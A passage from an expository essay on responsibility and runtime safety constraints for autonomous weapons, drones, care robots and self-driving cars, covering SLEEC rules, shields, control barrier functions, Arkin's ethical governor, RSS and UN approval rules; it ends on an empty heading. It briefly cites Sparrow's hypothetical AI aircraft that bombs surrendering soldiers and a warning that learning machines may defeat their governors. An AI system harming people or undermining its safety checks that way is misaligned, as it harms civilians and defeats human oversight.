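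The 2018 paper already contains much of an answer. The "system" that must respond to reasons includes the human operators as well as the device. If a commander keeps an anti-tank weapon away from farms, the commander and the weapon together respond to a reason that the weapon alone could not detect. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. They also accept that a system can meet the tracking condition when the reasons it responds to are bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control, and is guilty for that reason. So an inconsiderate owner's thermostat could pass the test. On this reading, Wood's limits on time, place and target are ways of achieving tracking, so the dispute is smaller than it looks.

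Wood's account and the tracking condition still differ over reasons that arise after the approval. Wood supposes that he can change the setting only early in the morning. If the colleague rings at noon to announce his visit, Wood wants a warmer room and can't have one, even though he has forgotten nothing. By his own account he presumably still controls the thermostat, since he chose it and knew how it worked. By the tracking condition he has lost control for the afternoon, because the system no longer responds to the reasons of the person it serves. The second answer seems closer to what people want from control. It also suggests that control by advance approval comes in degrees and weakens as time passes and the relevant facts change. New reasons are much more likely to arise during a drone's two-hour search than during a missile's ten-second flight.

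### Who answers for the result

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should be put on trial if an aircraft run by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, since killing without that responsibility treats the enemy like vermin. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets and could not predict the choices of a machine that learns from experience. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will go astray, and is rightly held responsible if one does. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the officer for them. The machine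 can't be punished either, because punishment requires the capacity to suffer. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not responsible for what they do.

Sparrow's argument is narrower than its reputation suggests, because he finds a gap in responsibility only when a machine acts on ends of its own. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so his argument allows an officer to be held responsible for Wood's anti-tank weapon. Wood thinks that no current or near-future machine acts on its own ends, and if he is right, the officer remains responsible. Approval in advance counts for less as machines come closer to doing so.

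Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose closing the responsibility gap with "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to accept responsibility for whatever the machines do. This guarantees that there is someone to blame, and blaming them is less unfair because they volunteered. But accepting responsibility for a machine that nobody understands gives that person no more control over it.

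Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks instead to the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among many people. This is more promising because each of them can control part of what happens, but it can still fail without anyone acting in bad faith. In a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. Nobody both understands the machine and feels responsible for its use, so the tracing condition fails.

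### What an approval must contain

Approving a system makes a person responsible for it only if they know what it is for, what it can't do and what the tests left out. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. The figure describes how well the image fits the robot's model, so it may be just as high for a cardboard cut-out made to fool the robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can learn all they need to know just because procedure requires it. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider, which includes whether the enemy could take over the software and how well the operators are trained.

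The scope needs bounds that the machine can detect or that people can enforce from outside, such as an area, a time limit and a list of permitted targets. It should also cover inaction. Devitt asks what an unmanned vessel should do if it passes a stranded boat full of civilians and helping them would reveal its position. Someone who leaves this case out of the directive has still made a choice, probably without noticing.

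An approval also needs an expiry date, because the facts behind it change. An hour may be too long for a weapon near a moving column of refugees, while a year may be fine for a lift. Changes to the machine should end the approval early, because a commander who studied the earlier software in a simulator has not studied the new version.

A named person has to sign, and that person should understand the system and accept that others will hold them responsible. In war, Devitt wants the officer who signs to know the system intimately, and suggests that more senior commanders should understand each directive under them and accept ultimate responsibility. For cars, she notes that Australia was considering laws that would make the company liable for errors while its software is driving. That would give victims someone to sue. But a company understands its software only through its staff, so it would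 be wise to name a staff member as well.

Finally, the approver must be able to refuse. Devitt argues that a commander who has been coerced or manipulated is not responsible for the decision. An officer who knows that refusing means being replaced by someone more willing is at least partly in that position. Responsibility then moves up to whoever arranged the choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a well-known philosophical example in which a captain tells a visitor named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. If Jim picks one, responsibility for that death traces back to the captain.

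## How a constraint is written and enforced while the system runs

An accountable person approves a constraint in words, which must then be translated into something the machine's software can compute. This translation takes a lot of work, even for a principle as short as "do not endanger bystanders".

*Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a drone that sprays water on a warehouse fire until the fire brigade arrives. The principle does not define who counts as a bystander or how close is dangerous. People settle such questions with common sense, but *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that what is obviously reasonable to people is very difficult to write down as requirements. Engineers therefore look for a stand-in that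 sensors can measure. The drone in the 2023 paper has a yes-or-no reading called "personNearby", which is true when its cameras and vision software have detected a person. If the drone can also estimate distance, its software can follow the instruction "stay at least 10 metres from any detected person".

That instruction is narrower than the principle. It does not protect a person the cameras miss, or someone 15 metres away beneath a wall that the water jet knocks over.

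### One principle in three forms

Suppose the fire has trapped a woman in a loading bay. The drone can spray from 10, 6 or 2 metres away from her, with a 20%, 60% or 90% chance of putting the fire out. The closer it flies, the more likely its rotors are to injure her. The people who approved the drone could have written the constraint in any of these forms:

- **Hard limit** (no expected benefit may outweigh it): never fly within 10 metres of a person.
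- **Weighted preference** (the drone can trade it against other aims): putting out the fire is worth 100 points, and each metre closer to a person than 10 metres costs 5 points.
- **Rule with exceptions** (it applies unless a listed condition defeats it): stay 10 metres from people, unless fire blocks a person's escape, in which case come no closer than 6 metres.

| Form | How the drone chooses | Where it sprays from |
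|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Rules out 6 and 2 metres | 10 metres |
| Weighted preference | Expects 20, 40 and 50 points at 10, 6 and 2 metres | 2 metres |
| Rule with exceptions | Exception applies, so only 2 metres is too close | 6 metres |

The hard limit is the easiest to predict and check, but here it probably lets the fire reach the woman. The weighted preference can handle situations that nobody listed, but its result depends on weights that are hard to judge. The drone would spray from 6 metres at 8 points per metre, and from 10 metres at 11 points. Few approvers could explain why the weight should be 5 rather than 8. The weights also don't account for who benefits. If nobody is trapped and a man is filming the fire, the drone will still fly to within 2 metres of him to save the warehouse.

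The rule with exceptions keeps the drone 10 metres from the man with the camera and lets it help the woman. An approver can read the rule and object to it. But the rule only works because someone thought of a trapped person beforehand.

### Where the exceptions come from

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for finding exceptions. The method produces SLEEC rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they cover. The paper's example is a robot that helps people dress at home.

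The method starts with broad principles, such as respect for the user's autonomy and privacy. The rule writers then list what the robot can do and match each principle to a capability. Autonomy, for instance, becomes "follow the user's spoken instructions", since the robot can recognise speech. A preliminary rule might then be that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. Next, users, carers, lawyers and others look for ways the rule could cause harm or clash with another principle. They add an exception for each problem, then check whether the exception creates a new problem.

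For the curtains, they end up with this:

1. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
2. Unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why.
3. Unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all.

The first exception protects privacy. It also overrides what the user asked for, which could upset them badly, so the rule writers added the second. They decided that severe distress is worse than a loss of privacy. Other people might disagree with that decision, but they can see it. Townsend and colleagues suggest stopping when further refinement no longer increases anyone's confidence in the rule, though they don't claim that such a list is ever complete.

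Exceptions can also contain assumptions that go out of date. Another of their rules tells the robot to close the curtains before dressing someone, unless the home is on the third floor or higher. The exception assumes that nobody can see in at that height, which would no longer be true if someone built a tower block across the street.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) notes that earlier work read "unless" as "or", which fails when a rule has two exceptions. In a rule about a robot opening curtains, for example, the robot may leave them closed if either exception holds, or only if both do, depending on how the conditions are grouped. Neither reading is right, because the second exception reverses the first. The paper therefore restates the rule as a chain in which each exception modifies what came before.

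### Finding conflicts and redundant rules

Two sensible rules can be impossible to follow together. One of Yaman and colleagues' rules sends the drone home within a minute if its battery is critically low and the air is cooler than 25 °C, which suggests there is no fire nearby. Another forbids it to fly home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm, because its operators may be at the home base and shouldn't be close to a loud siren.

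They find such conflicts by translating each rule into a precise description of which events it allows, and when. A program called a model checker then searches the possible sequences of events for a point where both rules apply and no event can occur, although time can still pass. In the example it found, the battery runs low at 20 °C, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and after another 47 seconds one rule requires the drone to go home while the other forbids it. The same method detects redundant rules. If one rule requires an alarm when the camera starts near a person, and another requires the alarm within two seconds, the first adds nothing.

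Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a more worrying pair of rules, for a care robot:

- If the smoke alarm goes off, call the emergency services within two minutes.
- If a person is on the floor, call them within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

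Suppose a man falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must call by the third minute but may not call before the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues resolve this conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute.

The rule about falls has another fault, which comparing rules in pairs would miss. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the robot would never call for help when the person needs it most. A second tool found this by checking the whole set of rules against a list of things the robot must remain able to do. The fix was to ban calling without the person's agreement only if the person is responsive, so the robot also needed a way to tell whether they are.

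Faults like these are common. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, report on nine systems for which ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others wrote 233 rules. The checks found 62 problems, or about one for every four rules. The tool can also detect when the rules fail to prevent a harm, but only if someone has listed that harm as a concern.

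Some conflicts appear only when circumstances change during a task. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a system is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient's consent changes. The new consent forbids the tracking, but another rule requires it to continue, so the controller gets stuck.

The people whose judgement matters most may struggle with these tools. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants, including a doctor, a lawyer and an ethicist, found the rules difficult and slow to write. This was partly because the early version of the software didn't point out simple errors such as an undefined event. An approver who can't follow the notation has to trust whoever translated the rule into it.

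### A care robot that follows its rules while it runs

A consistent set of rules still has no effect until something enforces it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, April 2026) describes software built to do this for a robot in a rehabilitation centre. Nine SLEEC rules govern how the robot guides diabetic patients through exercises and meals.

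The enforcement software is separate from the robot's own and has three main parts. A monitor turns sensor data into the conditions the rules mention, so a reading of 26 °C or more becomes "the room is too warm". An enforcer works out which rules apply and what they require. An executor translates those requirements into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned. Because the rules are in a separate file, the centre can change them without rewriting the robot's other software.

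The researchers generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the enforcer chose the expected action in all of them. The robot received its instruction an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and at most 104 milliseconds after. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of this. The enforcer as a whole took 43.6 milliseconds, probably because it also had to update its stored data and call the separate program that evaluates the rules. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of conditions in the rules, but a set about as large as a published set of 39 rules for a car took only about 15 milliseconds to evaluate.

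A delay of 76 milliseconds hardly matters to someone doing knee bends, but a drone at 15 m/s flies more than a metre in that time. In the SWIFT simulator tests, driving software did slightly worse when its commands arrived just 100 milliseconds late. For fast machines, the enforcer would have to be quicker and probably run on board.

The test defined "expected" behavior as what the rules prescribe, so the perfect score cannot show whether the rules are good. One rule covers a patient who has stopped exercising. Normally the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, but the rule has three exceptions, in order. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it stops and alerts a nurse. In the published logic, each exception applies only if all the earlier ones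 do too, so if a patient finished every repetition but hurt a knee, the robot would still show the next exercise a minute later.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary software. But in the version of the language that Yaman and colleagues use, the last exception that holds always overrides the others, so the robot would alert the nurse immediately. An approver who read the rule in plain English could easily expect one behaviour and get the other. The four experts who reviewed the rules were all computer scientists who had published on SLEEC methods, and a nurse might have asked about the knee.

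The test also supplied the conditions directly, so it did not show whether the robot could recognise a patient in pain. The team tried one rule on a real humanoid robot. The robot carried out the right action, but this prototype did not yet handle time limits.

### A complex planner and a simple checker

The care robot's enforcer intervenes when certain conditions arise. In a fast vehicle, the enforcer more often checks every action before it happens. A complex planner proposes an action, and the much simpler enforcer accepts it or substitutes a safer one. The planner may be a neural network that nobody fully understands, but if no action can bypass the enforcer, engineers can concentrate their proofs and tests on the enforcer.

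The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, is an early version of this idea. A sophisticated controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple, thoroughly tested one serves as a backup. A switch hands control to the backup if the machine gets close to a state from which the backup couldn't recover. For a drone, the backup might only brake and hover. The switch has to act early, because if the drone is already 20 metres from a crowd and flying too fast to stop in that distance, braking won't keep it from reaching the crowd.

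Shields apply similar reasoning to software that learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing a shield either before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe. In both cases, engineers need a model of how the environment responds to the machine's actions.

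Engineers can calculate which actions are safe by working backwards from accidents. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the machine has some strategy that avoids accidents whatever the environment does. The engineers mark every accident as unsafe, then mark every state from which the environment could force the machine into one already marked, and repeat the second step until they find no more. The shield allows only actions that keep the machine within the remaining states.

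Sometimes no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small grid world in which a character walks along a slippery path beside lava. The software calculates once, before training begins, how likely the character is to end up in the lava, and developers can set the shield to different risk thresholds. For a real vehicle or aircraft, that threshold would be part of the constraint, and someone accountable should approve it.

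### Limiting how fast the safety margin shrinks

A shield of this kind needs a list of possible states, which is awkward for a drone that can be anywhere and fly at any speed. Engineers can use a control barrier function instead, a method that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain in detail. They define a safety margin *h*, which is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The enforcer then makes sure that, at every moment:

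rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

In the simplest version, α is a fixed positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero.

Suppose *h* is the drone's distance from a boundary it must not cross, and α is one third per second. At 30 metres the drone may approach at up to 10 m/s, and at 3 metres at up to 1 m/s. If the planner commands 12 m/s at 30 metres, the enforcer reduces this to 10, the smallest change that meets the condition. If the planner commands 8, the enforcer does not change it. Some earlier methods did not let *h* shrink at all, so the drone could not have moved closer to the boundary. If a gust pushes the drone across, *h* becomes negative and the same condition requires the drone to fly back.

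The drone must also be physically able to meet the condition. Suppose it is flying at 15 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and takes 0.2 seconds to respond. It travels 3 metres before it responds and 22.5 metres while braking, so it must begin braking 25.5 metres before the boundary. If α were 1 per second, the condition would let the drone keep flying at 15 m/s until it was 15 metres away, which is too close to stop in time. If α is one third, the drone has to start slowing down 45 metres away and, ignoring the delay, never needs to brake harder than 5 m/s².

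Engineers can also subtract the stopping distance from *h*, so that the margin reaches zero at the last moment when braking still works. Safe-distance formulas for cars use a similar calculation.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build such a checker for weapons is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He proposed it in 2007, in work that the US Army funded, and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack.

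Arkin divided the constraints into prohibitions, which come largely from the laws of war, and obligations, which come from the rules of engagement and the mission's orders. The weapon may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. If an armed drone finds enemy soldiers it has been ordered to attack, an obligation applies, but a prohibition blocks the attack if they are standing in a cemetery that the drone may not strike. The drone also holds fire if it finds soldiers its orders do not mention, because no obligation applies. When both tests allow an attack, the governor searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm to civilians within limits that depend on the target's military importance.

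This design is cautious because the system holds fire if an order is missing. A missing prohibition is more dangerous, because the governor can't block an attack on grounds that nobody wrote down. Arkin's team tested a prototype in simulation, which supplied the software with facts such as "this is a cemetery". In a real war, establishing those facts is most of the difficulty. The logic can't determine whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or is guarding his family, which is the question that worries Asaro.

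*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that machines that learn during use may prevent their governors from enforcing ethical behaviour. This is a good reason to keep the governor separate from the learning software and to prevent that software from modifying it.

### What a proof leaves out

Engineers can sometimes prove that a machine with an enforcer will never break its constraints, but the proof applies only to a model of the world. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) discusses a project that used a model checker to test whether the control system of an unmanned aircraft follows the Rules of the Air. The result is evidence about the real aircraft only if the model represents it faithfully.

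A proven constraint also protects people only if the system's model identifies them correctly. If a drone's vision software mistakes a crouching man for a rubbish bag, the drone can keep its distance from every person in its model and still hit him, even though the proof is correct. The Uber car in Tempe labelled the woman in front of it a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Even a flawless enforcer of a rule about pedestrians would not have applied the rule to her if it relied on those labels.

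Designers respond to this uncertainty by adding margins. The drone above needs 25.5 metres to stop if everything works as specified, but 31.1 metres if a tailwind reduces its braking to 4 m/s². If its estimate of a person's position could also be wrong by 2 metres, it needs 33.1 metres. If the person might walk towards it at 1.5 m/s during the four seconds it takes to stop, it needs about 39 metres. These figures are only as good as the worst-case assumptions behind them, so the approval should state both, so that someone can question, for example, why the wind won't be stronger.

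Large margins make a machine less useful. On a busy street, a drone that must begin braking 39 metres from anyone will spend much of its time stopping, and its operators will want to reduce that distance. Uber's engineers faced similar pressure when they blocked hard braking for one second for fear of false alarms.

A margin for position error also doesn't protect a person the drone hasn't detected. Designers can reduce that risk by treating every unidentified object as a person, which causes more false alarms, or by adding a different type of sensor. If a camera and a heat sensor each miss one person in 100 and their failures are independent, together they would miss one in 10,000. Near a fire, the failures may well not be independent, because smoke can hide a person from the camera while the flames mask the person's body heat.

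The drone can also treat any area it can't see as if someone were there, and fly slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. If smoke cuts its view to 10 metres, it can fly at about 9 m/s with its normal braking and delay. But this works only if the drone can tell that its view has shortened.

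## Safe-distance rules for self-driving cars and how they are approved

The drone in the smoke can keep people safe by working out its own stopping distance. A car's safety in traffic also depends on other drivers, and the car can't guard against everything they might do. For example, a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't prevent the cars on either side from swerving into it, except by staying off the road.

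Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore set a narrower goal, which is that a self-driving car should never be the cause of a crash. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They start from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns this principle into formulas that a car can check as it drives. It covers five rules:

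1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

RSS sets hard limits that a runtime enforcer can apply to any planning software, but it doesn't choose a route or a lane. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the result as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively. Cars need that permission because one that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would block traffic in most cities.

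### The distance to the car in front

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between a car and the one ahead. The formula assumes the worst case that the model allows. The lead car brakes as hard as the model expects any car to brake. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, and then brakes only as hard as the model requires. The minimum gap *d* is:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*c*

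Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* the lead car's speed and *t* the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at *a* and then brakes at *b*, while the lead car brakes at *c*. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | 0.5 s response | 1.5 s response |
|---|---|---|---|
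| *vt* | Distance covered at the current speed during the response time | 10.0 m | 30.0 m |
| ½*at*² | Extra distance because the car may still be accelerating | 0.4 m | 3.4 m |
| (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* | Braking distance from the higher speed | 57.8 m | 75.0 m |
| − *u*² ÷ 2*c* | Lead car's braking distance, which gives the rear car more room | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| *d* | Minimum gap | 43.2 m | 83.4 m |

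Under the same rule, a computer that responds in half a second could follow 40 metres closer than an average driver who responds in 1.5 seconds.

### What the car must do when the gap is too small

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may still accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must not move again while the gap is too small. The lead car must not brake harder than 8 m/s².

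Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this prevents the rear car from hitting the lead car. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe. Before the cars could collide, the gap would have to shrink to the minimum safe distance, which is still just long enough for the rear car to stop in the worst case. So the rear car either stops or regains a safe gap, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks that far. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of the model with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

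RSS treats sideways movement similarly, by assuming that two cars drift towards each other during the response time and then straighten up. Cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions, so the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that closes in on the one ahead in its lane has to brake, while a car that drifts towards one beside it has to stop drifting. A driver who cuts in therefore can't shift the duty onto the driver behind.

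Under RSS, a car calculates its limits separately for each nearby road user, then obeys the strictest one. This keeps the calculation fast, but it only works if the limits never conflict. If RSS also required cars to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, a car might have to accelerate for one road user and brake for another.

If all road users obeyed these rules, there would be no collisions. For a single car on a real road, the claim is only that it won't cause a crash, as RSS defines causing one, if its sensors are accurate and other drivers stay within the limits the model assumes.

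### Choosing the numbers

People set those limits. The table below shows how the limits affect the minimum gap at 72 km/h and the number of cars per hour that one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly to that gap.

| Response time | Own braking | Lead car's braking | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m | 810 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
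| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m | 2,500 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 35 m | 1,800 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | No limit | 68 m | 980 |

Raising the car's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the gap from 43 to 24 metres, but the brakes and tyres must then deliver 6 m/s² every time. If they deliver only 4 in the worst case, the car hits the one in front at about 45 km/h.

Assuming that lead cars never brake harder than 6 m/s² shortens the required following distance by 8 metres. If the lead car then brakes at 8 m/s², a rear car that brakes only as hard as the rules require hits it at about 29 km/h. A rear car that brakes at 7 m/s², harder than the rules require, would stop in time. Under RSS, the lead driver would be responsible for the crash because they braked harder than the model allows, even if they did so to avoid a child.

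A safe-distance rule can cover every case only by assuming that the car in front could stop dead, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would make normal traffic impossible. Anyone who assumes a lower limit on braking accepts that some crashes will happen when a driver brakes harder than that, in return for more cars on the road. The proof can't determine how many crashes are worth it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and want regulators to set the values, with different ones for human drivers and for wet or icy roads.

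### Blame, uncertainty and traffic

Critics object that avoiding blame is a different aim from avoiding harm. Suppose a van is tailgating a car that follows RSS. A pedestrian steps out, the car brakes hard and the van runs into it. The van's driver is to blame, but the people in the car are still injured. A careful driver with a van close behind would leave extra room in front to be able to brake gently. The basic following rule doesn't require this, because it doesn't account for the vehicle behind.

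The fifth rule is a partial answer. When another driver fails to respond properly, the car must get out of the way if it can. The evasive move must stay within fixed limits on swerving and braking and must not break the car's duties to anyone else, so the car may not hit a scooter to escape a lorry. RSS doesn't settle whether the car should ever accept a light collision to prevent a deadly one, which is a question about choosing between victims.

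A second objection is that the car can't know the values it needs. It can't measure the brakes of the car in front, and its sensors may give the wrong position for that car. Researchers have worked on both problems. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites a study that calibrated the model on recordings of everyday driving and a version that allows for uncertain perception. IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, lists what a safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but doesn't fix the numbers. This makes it easier for outsiders to question a manufacturer's assumptions, though one company could still assume braking of 6 m/s² and another 8 m/s².

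The rules might also slow traffic. A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, more than the 1,500 in the worked example, and other drivers will tend to move into a 43-metre gap. *Vision Zero* (2019), which builds on RSS, says in response that the model aims for agile driving and that overly defensive cars would block the road. The table partly supports this, since better brakes raise the flow to 2,500 cars an hour. But with a fixed response time, flow improves only if the car relies on braking harder itself or assumes that other cars will brake less hard.

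### How regulators approve a self-driving car

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, such as EU members, where an authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

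Neither regulation is binding everywhere yet. Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object within six months, according to a legal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month. Countries that use the Global Technical Regulation each decide how much of it to put into national law, according to the US road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026). The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into its own regulations.

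Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft's central requirement, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This is very close to the aim of RSS, but the draft contains no formula or numerical thresholds. The draft also requires the car to try to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid. Uber's test car in Tempe would presumably have failed that requirement, because its software would not brake hard just to soften an impact.

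So regulators have not set the values, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted. Manufacturers choose their own and have to defend them.

#### The safety case

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why it is impractical to test the cars before launch by counting crashes instead. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal crash per million hours, or per 30 million miles at 30 mph. They want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to confirm, and any change to the planning software could mean repeating those miles.

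The UN rules therefore centre on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A manufacturer might claim, for example, that its car keeps enough distance to avoid hitting a vehicle that brakes ahead of it. The argument could use the RSS formula, and the evidence could include brake tests on wet roads, measurements of the software's response time and records of how hard people brake. An assessor can then ask why the company assumed braking of 8 m/s² rather than 9 m/s².

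The manufacturer must also state the car's operating conditions, including the types of road, the weather and the speed limits. It must support its claims with simulations, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulations are realistic enough to rely on. Authorities can demand further tests.

The company must also have a safety management system, a set of procedures for handling safety from development until long after the cars are on the road. Internal and external auditors check these procedures regularly. The company must also monitor its cars in service, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Each car carries a data recorder to help with this. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments*, said the rules rely more on these measures than on pass-or-fail tests.

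That seems a sensible choice for a car that will encounter situations no test includes, but it relies heavily on the people who assess the safety case. The manufacturer writes the safety case, knows far more about the car than the assessor does, and wants the car approved.

#### The competent and careful driver

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives the benchmark for these systems as performance "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", with no unreasonable safety risk. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

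The principle does not specify how quickly such a driver reacts or how far ahead they look. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they define and apply the benchmark. They may compare the car with a model of a human driver or with a description of good driving behaviour, and the guidance does not recommend one over the other. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard by assuming drivers of different ability. Comparing several safety cases may be an authority's best protection against a company choosing a driver with slow reactions as its benchmark.

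#### Gaps that regulators are still working on

Government experts began work on the next version of the rules in October 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists their papers. The United Kingdom found that some requirements have no matching assessment, and vice versa. It also raised the possibility of rules for what a car should do when expected remote help doesn't come. Waymo's cars had already had this problem in the San Francisco power cut.

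Japan asked how to regulate "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of a crash. A safety case for an end-to-end system could still use a separate enforcer that checks distances, but the enforcer would need its own information about where other cars are.

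Software updates are also difficult, because approval of one version doesn't cover the next. Waymo decides whether each new release of its software is ready for the road. A car that kept learning in traffic, like Matthias's lift, would soon be running software that nobody had assessed. The Netherlands proposed that companies manage changes to AI models through audited procedures, so that authorities don't have to approve every update. This would be much quicker, but the authority would be approving the company's way of making changes rather than the changes themselves.

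The list of road users that a self-driving car must take into account is unfinished. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and postponed the question, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Who answers when the car breaks the rules

The UN rules cover vehicle approval and leave liability to national law. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles much of the question of liability in advance. Its safety standard, that of "careful and competent human drivers", is almost the same as the UN's. Each approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives itself.

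Some cars will need a person on board who can take over. The authorities can't prosecute that person for how the car drives itself, but the person still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. They become responsible for the driving again if they take over or don't respond in time to a request to do so. If a car needs nobody on board, a licensed operator has to oversee its journeys.

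If a self-driving car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. Criminal penalties mainly apply to companies and managers that withhold safety information or give false information. An injured person claims from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

This resembles the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens propose for armed robots, in which someone agrees beforehand to take the blame. But the company can also change the software, so holding it responsible is fairer, and the threat of losing its authorisation gives it a reason to act. The Act can't guarantee that any particular employee understood the danger.

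### Waymo's crash record

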